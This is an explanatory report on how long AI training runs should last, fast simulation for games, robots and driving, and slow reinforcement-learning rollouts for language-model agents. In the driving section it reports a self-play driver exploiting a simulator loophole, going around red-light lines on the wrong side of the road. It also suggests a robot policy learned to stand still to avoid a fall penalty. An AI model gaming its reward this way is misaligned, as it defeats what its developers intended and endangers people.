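The developer gains by waiting until this much time is left before the deadline. After that, each day of waiting loses more training than better chips can make up for. The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor, so an improvement of 35% a year means that g = ln(1.35), or about 0.30.

In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that the computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. That gives a g of 0.281 and a best length of 3.6 years, so better chips alone are little reason to keep runs short. But a developer who starts later can also use better algorithms, and the two growth rates add. Sevilla and colleagues based the rate for algorithms on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which reported a 44-fold improvement in image-recognition algorithms over seven years. Epoch AI later updated both rates in *Frontier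 training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (Emberson and Edelman, 2025).

| What improves while the developer waits | Improvement per year | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2022 estimate | 1.32 times | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms, 2022 estimates | 1.32 and 1.72 times | 1.2 years |
| Chips and algorithms, 2025 estimates | 1.35 and 3 times | 8.6 months |
| Chips as in 2025, faster algorithms | 1.35 and 10 times | 4.6 months |

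Algorithmic progress accounts for almost four-fifths of g in the 2025 estimate, and its rate is the less certain of the two components. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of around three- to fourfold progress a year, while the rate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* would imply a best length of less than three months. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the best length is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

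The faster the field improves, the shorter the best training run. A run of the best length ends when the available chips and algorithms are together about 2.7 times as good as the ones the developer started with. This ratio is the same for any rate of improvement g, so the field reaches it sooner when progress is faster.

The best length depends on how quickly chips improve, not on how fast they already are. If a chip twice as fast is on sale today and progress then continues as before, g and the best length stay the same, so the developer should train for just as long and get twice the compute. If chips started to double in speed per dollar every year, the best length would fall only from 8.6 months to 6.7, because algorithms would still contribute more than half of g.

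The formula also shows how much a developer loses by choosing a different length. If x is the length of a run divided by the best length, the run gets a fraction x × e^(1 − x) of the maximum effective compute.

| Length of run | Share of the maximum effective compute |
|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 53% |
| 4.3 months | 82% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 17 months | 74% |
| 34 months | 20% |

A developer can therefore halve the run and lose less than a fifth of the effective compute. Releasing a model four months earlier may easily be worth that loss, so it is better to treat 8.6 months as an upper limit than as a target.

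### Budgets that grow during the run

AI companies' budgets have grown much faster than chips have improved, which seems to be another reason to wait. If a developer has to buy all its chips at the start, including budget growth along with the 2022 rates of improvement in chips and algorithms cuts the best length for a training run from 1.2 years to 6.5 months.

But the developer could start with the money it has and add more chips as more money comes in. Sevilla and colleagues call this hardware swapping. If I(S) is the budget at the start and I′(u) is the rate at which new money arrives at a later time u, the total is

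compute by the deadline = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du

where the integral runs from S to T. The first term covers the original chips. The integral adds the chips bought later, each of which works for the time that remains. An early start no longer means missing out on later money, so the growth of the budget drops out of the calculation. With chips as the only thing that improves, the best length goes back to 3.6 years.

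In May 2026, Epoch AI added a case in which algorithms improve as well. The developer can add chips during the run but must keep the algorithms it started with. In this case, the best run length at the 2022 rates is 10.2 months.

That is shorter than the 1.2 years for chips and algorithms with a fixed budget, so growing budgets matter again in this case. When a budget grows quickly, most of the chips arrive late in the run. Delaying the start loses little computation, because few chips would be running in the early months, while better algorithms make better use of every chip that arrives afterwards. With the 2025 rates for chips and algorithms and the 2022 rate for budgets, the same formula gives about 6.6 months.

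Real developers fall somewhere between these cases. Adding chips during a run takes engineering work, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and a model designed for one chip may run less efficiently on the next. But developers can replace parts of the original method by training an existing model further with newer techniques. If they could freely upgrade both chips and algorithms during a run, they would have little reason to delay the start.

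### Training time is growing towards the limit

Emberson and Edelman found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year among 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch AI found slower growth among notable AI models of all kinds, at 1.2-fold a year since 2010.

Longer runs have been a surprisingly large source of growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips per run has grown 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, longer runs account for about a third of the growth and faster chips for a little over a quarter.

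If training time keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, it will reach the 8.6-month limit in about May 2027. Epoch AI's confidence interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 2.6-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several clusters, although large clusters tend to use each chip less efficiently.

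The 2027 date is an extrapolation, and developers don't have to train up to the limit. Beam's pretraining took only 22 days in 2026, although Beam may be too small to count as a frontier model by Epoch AI's definition.

Sevilla and colleagues also expected failures to keep runs short. They cited Meta's log of training its OPT model, in which frequent failures kept the company from training continuously for more than a day or two. This argument is now weaker. According to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every half hour, but engineers can regularly save the run's state and resume from the last saved copy.

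### Whether developers choose this way

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a paper from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI researchers and Harvard students, tested the model on past training runs. Of the 746 runs it started with, only 95 had the necessary data, such as how long the run took.

The longest of the 95 training runs took six months, which ruled out the model's shortest limit of 5.4 months. That limit accounted for better chips, growing budgets and a newer estimate of algorithmic progress, and assumed that developers didn't swap hardware during a run. The six-month run was consistent with the other limits, which ranged from 9 months to 3.6 years.

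The test found little sign that developers choose the length of a run the way the model assumes. If they wanted the most compute for their money, they would generally use recent chips, but the average run used a chip about 2.5 years old, which roughly halved the computing speed they got per dollar. The same was true of the longest and largest runs. Developers who trained for longer should also have had somewhat worse hardware than others in the same year, because they started earlier. The data showed no such relationship except in 2016, which had only four runs.

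Longer runs got much more compute per dollar. In the test, this counts as evidence against the model, because developers who had already found the best length would gain nothing by training longer. It is evidence against the model as a description of what developers do, but hardly against its upper limit, because we would expect the same result if nearly all runs were well below that limit, where compute per dollar rises almost in proportion to length.

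Developers have good reasons to behave differently. New chips come out every one to two years, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually doesn't give access to better ones. If a developer knows that a chip twice as fast will arrive in w months, waiting for it allows more computation only when the deadline is more than 2w months away. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that they and other researchers rarely think about delaying a run for better hardware, partly because jumps in hardware performance are hard to predict.

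The model also counts the full price of the chips against a single run, even though developers keep them afterward. A company that already owns a cluster mostly has to decide how to use it next. A company that can rent unlimited chips should wait until just before the deadline and then rent an enormous number. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their model doesn't apply to small renters. The critical batch size limits how far anyone can take this strategy.

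Sevilla and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism in 2022. They argued that the limit would hold even if developers didn't plan the length of their runs, because competition would select for good lengths. Many companies start runs at different times, and the company that releases the model with the most compute in any given quarter will be the one whose run was closest to the best length.

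That argument works better as a case against very long runs than as a prediction of the winner. A company that trains for half the best length can make up for it with a budget about 22% larger, and leading companies' budgets differ by more than that. A run of almost three years would need five times the budget to keep up. Competition is therefore likely to rule out multi-year runs with fixed methods, while leaving companies free to choose almost any length between three months and a year. The test of the model supports a similar conclusion. It showed with more than 95% confidence that the model doesn't describe past decisions, though the researchers still found its limits plausible.

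### When to stop

Once a run has started, the money already spent on it shouldn't affect when it stops. The developer should stop when another day of training is expected to add less value than the cluster's next best use, such as experiments, training a different model or serving customers. Another day also delays the release, so the developer should account for the value lost to the delay.

The gain from each day shrinks as the run goes on. Extending the 29-day run by one day adds about 3.4% to its compute. According to the re-fitted scaling law, that removes only about 0.6% of the reducible error. Whitfill and colleagues' slope implies that it lengthens the time horizon by about 1.5%. Their slope comes from comparing models of different sizes, so it is only a rough guide to the value of extra days.

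For comparison, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by about 0.33% a day, so the extra day of training improves the model almost five times as much as the frontier advances that day. The two rates become equal after about four and a half months of training. A developer who cared only about keeping up with the frontier should train until then, so one who stops after a month must have a better use for the chips.

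Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024 that the company had expected the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to stop improving much by the end of its 15 trillion tokens. Instead, "it was still learning", and more text would probably have made it somewhat better. Meta stopped anyway so that it could use the chips to start testing ideas for Llama 4.

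Such experiments compete with final training runs for compute and use a large share of it. Epoch AI reported in March 2026, after the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the stock market, that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research and development compute. Faster chips speed up both training and experiments, so they don't by themselves give a developer reason to train for longer.

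In practice, developers partly decide when to stop a training run before they start it. Many training methods gradually shrink the adjustments to the model until they reach zero at a planned final step. For example, in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) matched this schedule to the amount of text in each run. Stopping early would leave the schedule unfinished, and training past the final step requires a new one.

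### Training small models for longer

The best point to stop training also depends on what the model is for. The usual ratio for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, as in Chinchilla. Many developers now use far more tokens per parameter because a small model trained this way can reach a low loss and is cheaper to run afterwards, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

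| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2, small version | 7 billion | 2 trillion | About 290 |
| Llama 3, 70B version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | About 210 |
| Gemma, from Google | 7 billion | 6 trillion | About 860 |
| Llama 3, 8B version | 8 billion | 15 trillion | About 1,900 |

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out when this saves compute overall. Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third as many as training. For a model with N parameters, the developer should therefore minimise

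total compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens processed in use

while keeping the loss at the desired level. A smaller model needs more training tokens to reach that loss, but it saves compute every time someone uses it.

Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. Sardana and colleagues calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more text would need 17% less compute for training and use combined. If the developer instead wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text. Training it takes about 29% more compute, so the run would last about 29% longer on the same cluster, but total compute, including use, falls by 28%.

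These percentages are approximate because Sardana and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' original formula, before its fit was corrected, and their own experiments suggest that it overestimates the benefit of very long training. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones, which they trained on at most 1,000, did not plateau either. But at high ratios of tokens to parameters, extra text helped less than formulas fitted to ordinary runs predicted.

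The case for small models gets stronger if users let the model try a problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small model can make more attempts on the same budget, and Roberts and colleagues tested whether the extra attempts make up for its lower quality.

In one experiment, two models received the same training compute. One had 455 million parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter, and the other had 37 million parameters and about 3,100 tokens per parameter. With equal compute for answering, the larger model could make about two attempts at each question and the smaller one about 27. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the smaller model succeeded 50% of the time and the larger one 27%.

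The longer-trained small models won on all eight tests, but every model had fewer than a billion parameters, and on several tests even the winners solved only a few per cent of the questions. Counting a question as solved when any attempt is right also assumes that someone can identify the right attempt, which is easier for computer code than for an essay. Models trained on so much text are also harder to adapt afterwards, although the small ones kept their lead when Roberts and colleagues trained them further on three of the tests.

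The two models used the same training compute, so in principle the smaller one could be trained in the same time. But it needed about 12 times as much text, and therefore more sequential training steps, so adding chips to such a run stops helping sooner.

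## What faster-than-real-time simulation has achieved in games, robotics and driving

Robots and self-driving cars learn by acting, and an hour of real-world experience takes an hour to collect. Simulation removes this limit, so robotics and driving are where faster computing should be most likely to speed up AI progress.

### How simulators run faster than real time

A simulator advances in small steps. Each step in a driving simulator might cover a tenth of a second of traffic, but it takes only as long as the computer needs to calculate it, so one way to go faster is to calculate less. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a driving simulator from Apple that doesn't render images. It represents cars as boxes with a position and a speed. It also calculates in advance what a driver would observe of the road from each part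 of the map, then looks up the results during training.

Another way is to run many copies at once. Graphics chips are good at doing the same calculation on thousands of sets of numbers, so they can update thousands of simulated robots together. Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds, each with up to 150 vehicles, on eight chips.

Keeping the physics and the learning on the same chip also speeds up training. Older simulators ran on ordinary processors while the neural network ran on a graphics chip. Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* that the two had to exchange data over a slow connection throughout training. Nvidia's Isaac Gym, from 2021, moved the whole training loop onto the graphics chip. In *EvoRL*, Zheng, Cheng and Tan (2025) put the resulting training speed-up at 100 to 1,000 times, and attribute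 most of the gain from such simulators to the number of copies of the simulation they can run.

According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, Gigaflow simulates traffic 360,000 times faster than real time, or about 42 years of driving every hour, summed over all the cars. If the simulated worlds are half full on average, about 2.9 million cars share that total, and each one drives for only about an eighth of a second per real second. A full training run lasts just under ten days and adds up to 9,500 years of driving, but the average car's share is little more than a day. Gigaflow is fast because it simulates many cars at once, and any single journey would be quicker on a real road. This works because a driver can learn most skills from short stretches of traffic. The same approach would help much less with a task that takes months from start to finish.

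### Games

Games were the first big success for fast simulation. They suit it well because a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess. DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2018 that its AlphaZero program learned chess in nine hours by playing 44 million games against itself. At an hour a game, that is about 5,000 years of play. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's TPUs to produce the games and overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours.

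OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, and beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI reported that it had played about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months, or 250 years per day of training. OpenAI ran each match at about half normal speed because its machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once.

Much of the ten months went into changes to the game and to OpenAI's program. OpenAI later trained a new version from scratch with the final design in two months, and it won more than 98% of its matches against the old one. Knowing the right design from the start would have saved most of the time, even with the same kind of simulator.

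Self-play suits fast simulation particularly well because the opponents improve along with the learner. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum, since practice gets harder without anyone designing harder exercises. A learner facing only a fixed opponent would eventually gain little from more play.

### Robots that train in minutes

The Isaac Gym simulator brought similar speeds to robotics. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin et al., 2022) trained thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot on a single graphics chip. The robot learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in 20 minutes. This kind of training had previously taken days. The learned controller also worked on a real robot.

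Free software has since made such training routine. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) provides simulated robots and training tools, and most of its tasks take only minutes to train on one graphics chip. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, used it to train a four-legged robot to follow joystick commands. They ran 8,192 copies of the simulated robot for a total of 250 million steps on an Nvidia gaming card. Training took about eight minutes, after three minutes of preparing the program to run.

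Training robots to navigate has become even faster. FlashNav, by Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), trains a robot to reach a goal without hitting anything. Its simulator is little more than a floor plan, with flat robots and simulated distance sensors. The robot receives a reward for getting closer to the goal, a larger one for arriving, and a penalty for a collision. The five types of robot took 17 to 33 seconds on average to complete 100 successful training episodes in a row. The researchers tested four of these types on a map that was new to the robots, where they succeeded about 91% of the time.

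Wang and colleagues repeated the training on different chips and with different learning algorithms, which allows a rough comparison of their effects. One wheeled robot took 18.5 seconds to reach 100% success on an Nvidia RTX 4090 and 16.8 seconds on the newer RTX 5090. The computers also had different main processors, so the graphics chip may not account for the whole difference. On the RTX 5090, replacing the slowest of three algorithms with the fastest cut the time from 47.9 to 16.8 seconds.

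Training a robot for one task is easier than training it for many. Joshi and colleagues built a test with 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or opening a tap. After a billion steps, one policy (the network that chooses the actions) succeeded about 87% of the time on ten tasks but only 63% on all 50. The best of several network designs raised the success rate on all 50 to 79%. The scoring is somewhat lenient, because an attempt counts as a success if the object is close enough to its target at any moment, even if it doesn't stay there.

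### When more copies stop helping

A faster simulator speeds up training only if the learning algorithm can use the extra experience. Joshi and colleagues compared two algorithms on the same simulator. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common choice for such work, processed 200 million steps in about 22 minutes. Soft actor-critic (SAC) needed about 12 hours and still succeeded less often. SAC reuses old experience many times, so it spends most of its time on learning, and faster simulation speeds it up little. When Joshi and colleagues limited SAC to as many rounds of learning as PPO, its success rate fell to almost zero.

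FlashNav provides a cleaner measurement because it changes only the number of copies. The simulator alone ran 3.9 to 8.2 times as fast with 1,024 copies as with 64, depending on the robot. Wang and colleagues timed the whole training process for only one robot, and it processed experience just 1.69 times as fast with the larger number of copies. Training ran at 72% of the simulator's own speed with 64 copies and at 31% with 1,024, when most of the chip's time went into choosing actions and adjusting the network.

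*GGraph* (Rampuria, Garg and colleagues, 2026) addressed a different limit, the speed at which robots exploring unknown buildings can update their maps of places and the paths between them. An earlier system, ARiADNE, updated these maps on an ordinary processor. GGraph updates them on a graphics chip and simulates about 6,500 steps per second instead of 244, which is 27 times as fast. A policy trained this way matched ARiADNE's published one after about two hours instead of 24. Not all of that twelvefold gain came from the simulator, because the researchers had also switched the learning algorithm from SAC to PPO. But PPO needs so much experience that it would have been impractical with the old simulator.

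Rampuria and colleagues then varied the number of robots while keeping each batch of experience at 16,384 steps. Each robot contributed 32 steps to a batch when there were 512 robots, but only four when there were 4,096, which is often too few to show whether a decision was good. Early learning was slower with 2,048 or 4,096 robots than with 512.

Other researchers had already found that PPO eventually stops benefiting from more copies. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that part of the reason can be fixed. If all the copies begin a task at the same moment, they are all at the same stage of it, so one batch might contain only robots reaching for a block and a later one only robots stacking it. The benefit of extra copies faded with ordinary PPO, but when the copies started at different moments, adding more kept shortening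 the time to a 70% success rate, even beyond 6,000 copies.

In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) give an explanation similar to the one for critical batch size, with batches of experience instead of text. If the policy changes too much in response to one noisy batch, it keeps jumping around a good solution without settling on it. Running more copies of the simulation makes each batch less noisy and also makes the policy change less relative to the amount of experience.

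They tested this in Kinetix, a simulator that generates an endless variety of two-dimensional physics puzzles. With the usual settings, performance stopped improving after fewer than ten billion steps and then got worse. With over a million copies, 512 times the usual number, it kept improving up to a trillion steps. That took 128 graphics chips. In a separate test on robot tasks, after the researchers corrected one setting, the amount of data in each adjustment, PPO gained much more from extra copies than an earlier study had found.

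The number of copies also matters more for some tasks and algorithms than for others. *Parallel Q-Learning* (2023) tested up to 16,384 copies. On a difficult task with a simulated hand, PPO learned much worse with fewer copies. The paper's own algorithm did about equally well with any number except the smallest, 256.

The number of copies beyond which simulation stops helping isn't fixed, and better algorithms have raised it several times. But the learning itself still takes computation, as FlashNav shows. Beukman and colleagues also studied only tasks with frequent rewards. A robot that almost never succeeds by chance may learn little even from a million copies, if they all fail.

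### Driving

Gigaflow, the most ambitious of these projects, uses a single network with six million parameters to control every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each earns rewards for reaching its destination and loses points for things like collisions and running red lights. The weights on these rewards vary, so some drivers are cautious while others ignore traffic lights, and none can tell which kind is coming towards them. The system never uses recordings of human driving.

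Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their driver on three public driving benchmarks, and it beat the best earlier system on each, although those systems were each specialised for one benchmark. On the largest, which reconstructs traffic recorded by Waymo's cars, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged their driver at fault in five. At their price of under $5 per million kilometres, the training run of 1.6 billion kilometres cost less than $8,000.

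In simulation, the Gigaflow driver averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and as many as one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. The Gigaflow driver shared the road with copies of itself and was given the exact positions of nearby vehicles, so its result doesn't show that it would be safer than a person on a real street.

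An attempt to build on Gigaflow shows how much depends on details other than speed. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, want to use this kind of driver on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained two networks on a detailed map of the city, each for eight to ten days on a single chip. They tested the networks in CARLA, one of the simulators Gigaflow's developers had used.

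| Driver | Simulated experience | CARLA driving score | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 9,500 years | 93 | 97% |
| Sisask and colleagues, simpler network | 630 years | 30 | 56% |
| Sisask and colleagues, Transformer | 57 years | 29 | 84% |

The Transformer completed far more of the route than the simpler network with less than a tenth of the experience, so a lack of practice probably isn't the only reason for the Estonian drivers' results in the table. More practice also wouldn't have fixed many of the Transformer's mistakes. Its training never penalised it for ignoring a stop sign, so it usually stopped only when another car was coming. CARLA also defines running a red light more strictly than the training simulator did, and this difference accounted for about 84% of the red-light violations that the researchers examined.

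In the other 16%, the driver exploited a loophole in how the training simulator represented red lights. Each red light was a line across the lane, with a penalty for crossing it. The line didn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the driver went around it on the wrong side of the road. A faster simulator would have given the driver more chances to find this loophole.

Gigaflow's driver also had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. The amount of driving is probably not the main reason it copes with unfamiliar traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained drivers through self-play for 100 billion steps and found that this did not prepare them for traffic that followed different rules. The paper credits Gigaflow's varied driving styles with helping to address this problem.

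### From simulation to the real world

A policy that works in a simulator can fail on a real robot because the simulator is inaccurate about something, such as how slippery the floor is or how quickly a motor responds. The usual remedy is domain randomization, in which the developer varies these properties between copies of the simulation. The policy then has to work in many slightly different worlds, one of which may be similar enough to reality. Fast simulation makes this practical, since each extra variation requires more experience.

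The same problem arises between two simulators. Sisask and colleagues' drivers made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the training simulator randomly varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, by up to 10% in either direction.

Naik and colleagues tested domain randomization on a real four-legged robot. On a wet vinyl sheet, a policy trained with one fixed level of friction fell in three of ten trials, while a policy trained with varying friction never fell. This is weak evidence, because if both policies were equally good, all three falls would still happen to the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten. The result was much clearer on a slope at an indoor site that imitates the Moon's surface, where a policy trained without randomization fell in nine of ten trials. Another policy, trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees, either crossed or stopped halfway,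 possibly because it had learned that standing still avoids the penalty for a fall.

| Real-world test | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of robot crossing cluttered rooms (Wang and colleagues) | 30–50 seconds | Reached the goal in 20 of 20 trials |
| Four-legged robot on wet vinyl, varied friction (Naik and colleagues) | About 11 minutes | No falls in 10 trials |
| Same robot and surface, fixed friction (Naik and colleagues) | About 11 minutes | 3 falls in 10 trials |
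| Four-legged robot exploring an office floor (Rampuria and colleagues) | 1.5 hours | Completed its one reported run |

These results are impressive for such short training times, but the samples are small. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Each of the four robots also did all its counted trials in a single room arrangement. Wang and colleagues report that the robots avoided pedestrians who stepped into their path, but don't give a success rate for those tests.

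Walking and navigation transfer well partly because the policy needs little information about the world. The office robot's policy trained entirely on two-dimensional grids, but it worked on the robot because it received the same kind of map of places and paths as in training. At glass doors, the cameras detected free space in closed rooms, so the policy chose destinations that the robot couldn't reach. The mapping software then removed these places from the map, and the robot moved on.

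Less realistic simulation sometimes works better. Wang and colleagues cite work on visual navigation in which a simpler model of the robot's movement gave better results on real robots. The simpler simulator ran faster, which allowed more practice, and the policy couldn't learn to rely on inaccurate details of the physics.

Tasks that involve handling objects are harder, because small errors in simulating friction and contact add up quickly when a hand turns an object. *MuJoCo Playground* does report successful transfer to robot hands and arms as well as to walking robots. But OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube with about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and in 2019 it reported that the real hand finished the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time and easier ones 60% of the time. A conventional program chose which faces to turn, so the failures came from the handling.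 Naik and colleagues note that simulators don't represent non-rigid objects well, which would include cloth, cables and many kinds of food.

People are also difficult to simulate because self-play finds behaviour that works among copies of the same driver, and human drivers may have different habits. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this as one of the main obstacles to using such systems on real roads, because a policy that only maximises its reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It therefore adds a reward for driving the way a model of human drivers would. This makes the driver more predictable, but the simulation now depends on human data that it can't produce.

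Self-driving cars also have to work out where everything is. *Pictura* (2026) notes that the drivers in simulators like Gigaflow receive a description of the scene that few on-board sensors could supply. Producing realistic camera images for millions of drivers would take far more computation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead uses a simulator that draws simple images from the driver's point of view and is still fast enough for self-play. A driving simulator's speed therefore depends heavily on how much of the real task it leaves out.

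### Learned simulators

Programmers write the rules of an ordinary simulator by hand. A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network that learns from recorded examples to predict what will happen next. It can imitate things that nobody knows how to program, but it has to run a large network to produce every frame, which removes much of the speed advantage.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, creates a world from a written description and lets a user move around in it. It produces 24 frames per second, so its real-time factor is about 1. The world stays consistent for only a few minutes, and the company lists other weaknesses, including a limited range of actions and difficulty with several independent characters in the same scene. These are serious drawbacks for training. An agent that practises for long enough may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

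Dreamer 4, also from Google DeepMind in 2025, provides better evidence that skills practised in a learned simulator work outside it. Its developers trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded play in the building game Minecraft. The agent then practised only inside that model, which runs at about the speed of the game on a single chip. In the real game, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of attempts and found diamonds in 0.7%. Finding diamonds can take over 20,000 actions, and no previous agent had done it without practising in the game itself. But Minecraft is itself a simulation, with simpler physics than the real world.

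There is also some evidence from real robots. In DayDreamer (2022), researchers at Berkeley had a four-legged robot learn a world model from its own movements and practise in the model's predictions. It learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a hand-written simulator. Rudin and colleagues' simulated robots learned faster, but someone first had to build an accurate simulator of the robot.

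Waymo announced a world model based on Genie 3 in February 2026. The model generates camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Waymo can use it to create situations that its cars almost never meet, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, and for this variety matters more than speed. It isn't possible to tell from the safety record of Waymo's cars how much the model helps, because the record also reflects real driving and the company's other simulators.

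### New abilities or cheaper old ones

Much of the recent work in robotics shortens the training needed for existing abilities. Robots could walk and navigate before anyone could train them in minutes. In one large indoor simulation, Rampuria and colleagues' robot travelled an average of 1,048 metres to explore the building, after 1.5 hours of training. ARiADNE's reported distance was 1,042 metres, after 24 hours of training. The newer robot therefore needed over 90% less training time for practically the same ability.

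FlashNav may also have improved performance slightly. On a public test of navigation in very cluttered spaces, it reached the goal in 94% of trials, against 88% for the best earlier method in the comparison. But this version followed a route from a conventional planning program. Without the route, it succeeded in 80% of trials.

The clearest new abilities come from projects that used fast simulation to gather more experience instead of finishing sooner. AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and Gigaflow all used thousands of years of practice, which no real-time system could have provided. Kinetix reached a level of performance that the usual settings had never approached. Each project also needed a suitable algorithm, but without fast simulation that algorithm would have had too little experience to learn from.

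Faster training can also help indirectly, because developers often have to adjust a reward many times before a robot behaves as intended. *MO-Playground* (2026) notes that short training times make these repeated trials much easier. When a run takes 11 minutes instead of several days, a developer can find and correct a mistake in the same morning.

Faster simulation doesn't speed up real-world tests. Naik and colleagues estimate that training a policy for slopes would take about 15 minutes with an automated schedule. To compare their slope policy with two others, they ran the robot 60 times at the lunar test site, all in real time.

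## Training language-model agents on tasks that take real time

A simulated robot can get hours of practice in a few seconds because its simulator leaves out most of the world. A language model learning to write software practises in a sandbox that runs real programs, so it has to wait for them to finish. This practice is now a large part of training. Beam's reinforcement learning lasted about four weeks and used roughly twice as much chip time as its pretraining.

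### Why a rollout is slow

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so extra chips can't start on the end of a rollout while others write the beginning. For every new token, the chips also have to read the model's active parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Developers therefore run many rollouts at once on the same chips, so that they can use each read for all of them. This raises throughput but makes each rollout a little slower.

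Long tasks make the problem worse. The model keeps a record of everything it has read and written in the chip's fastest memory. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, long sessions strain this memory's capacity, and software has to move part of the record to slower storage. Reading a long history also delays the model's first word. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that this delay grows with the square of the history's length for two versions of GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Making the history ten times as long would multiply the delay by about 100 for the GPT-5.6 versions and by about ten for the Claude models.

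An agent (a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools) also has to wait for those tools. Compiling a program or running its tests mostly happens on ordinary processors, so a faster accelerator doesn't shorten the wait.

Finally, rollouts have to wait for each other. In a popular method called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares the attempts:

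advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. The simplest version waits until every attempt in a batch has a score before updating the model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used batches of 48 maths problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts in total. If one attempt in a hundred takes three times as long as usual, a batch this size has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one such attempt.

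### A one-hour task and a thousand steps

Suppose an agent's task takes an hour. The model spends 48 minutes writing 144,000 tokens, at 50 per second, and 12 minutes waiting for tools. Training takes a thousand learning steps, and every step uses rollouts from the latest version of the model. The rollouts alone then take 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, even if the developer has enough chips to run a whole batch at once.

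| Change | Time per step | Time for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 42 days |
| Twice as many chips, used for bigger batches | 60 minutes | 42 days |
| Tokens written twice as fast | 36 minutes | 25 days |
| Tokens written ten times as fast | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| Tokens written instantly | 12 minutes | 8 days |

If every batch contains one three-hour rollout, training takes 125 days instead of 42, and most of the chips sit idle for two-thirds of that time.

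### Learning from slightly outdated rollouts

Asynchronous training removes much of this waiting. Some chips produce rollouts continuously while others update the model. The model changes before a rollout is finished, so the rollout reflects a slightly older version. To correct for this, the software divides the probability that the current model gives each token by the probability that the older version gave it, and weights the token by the result. This correction becomes unreliable when the two versions differ a lot, so developers usually cap the weight.

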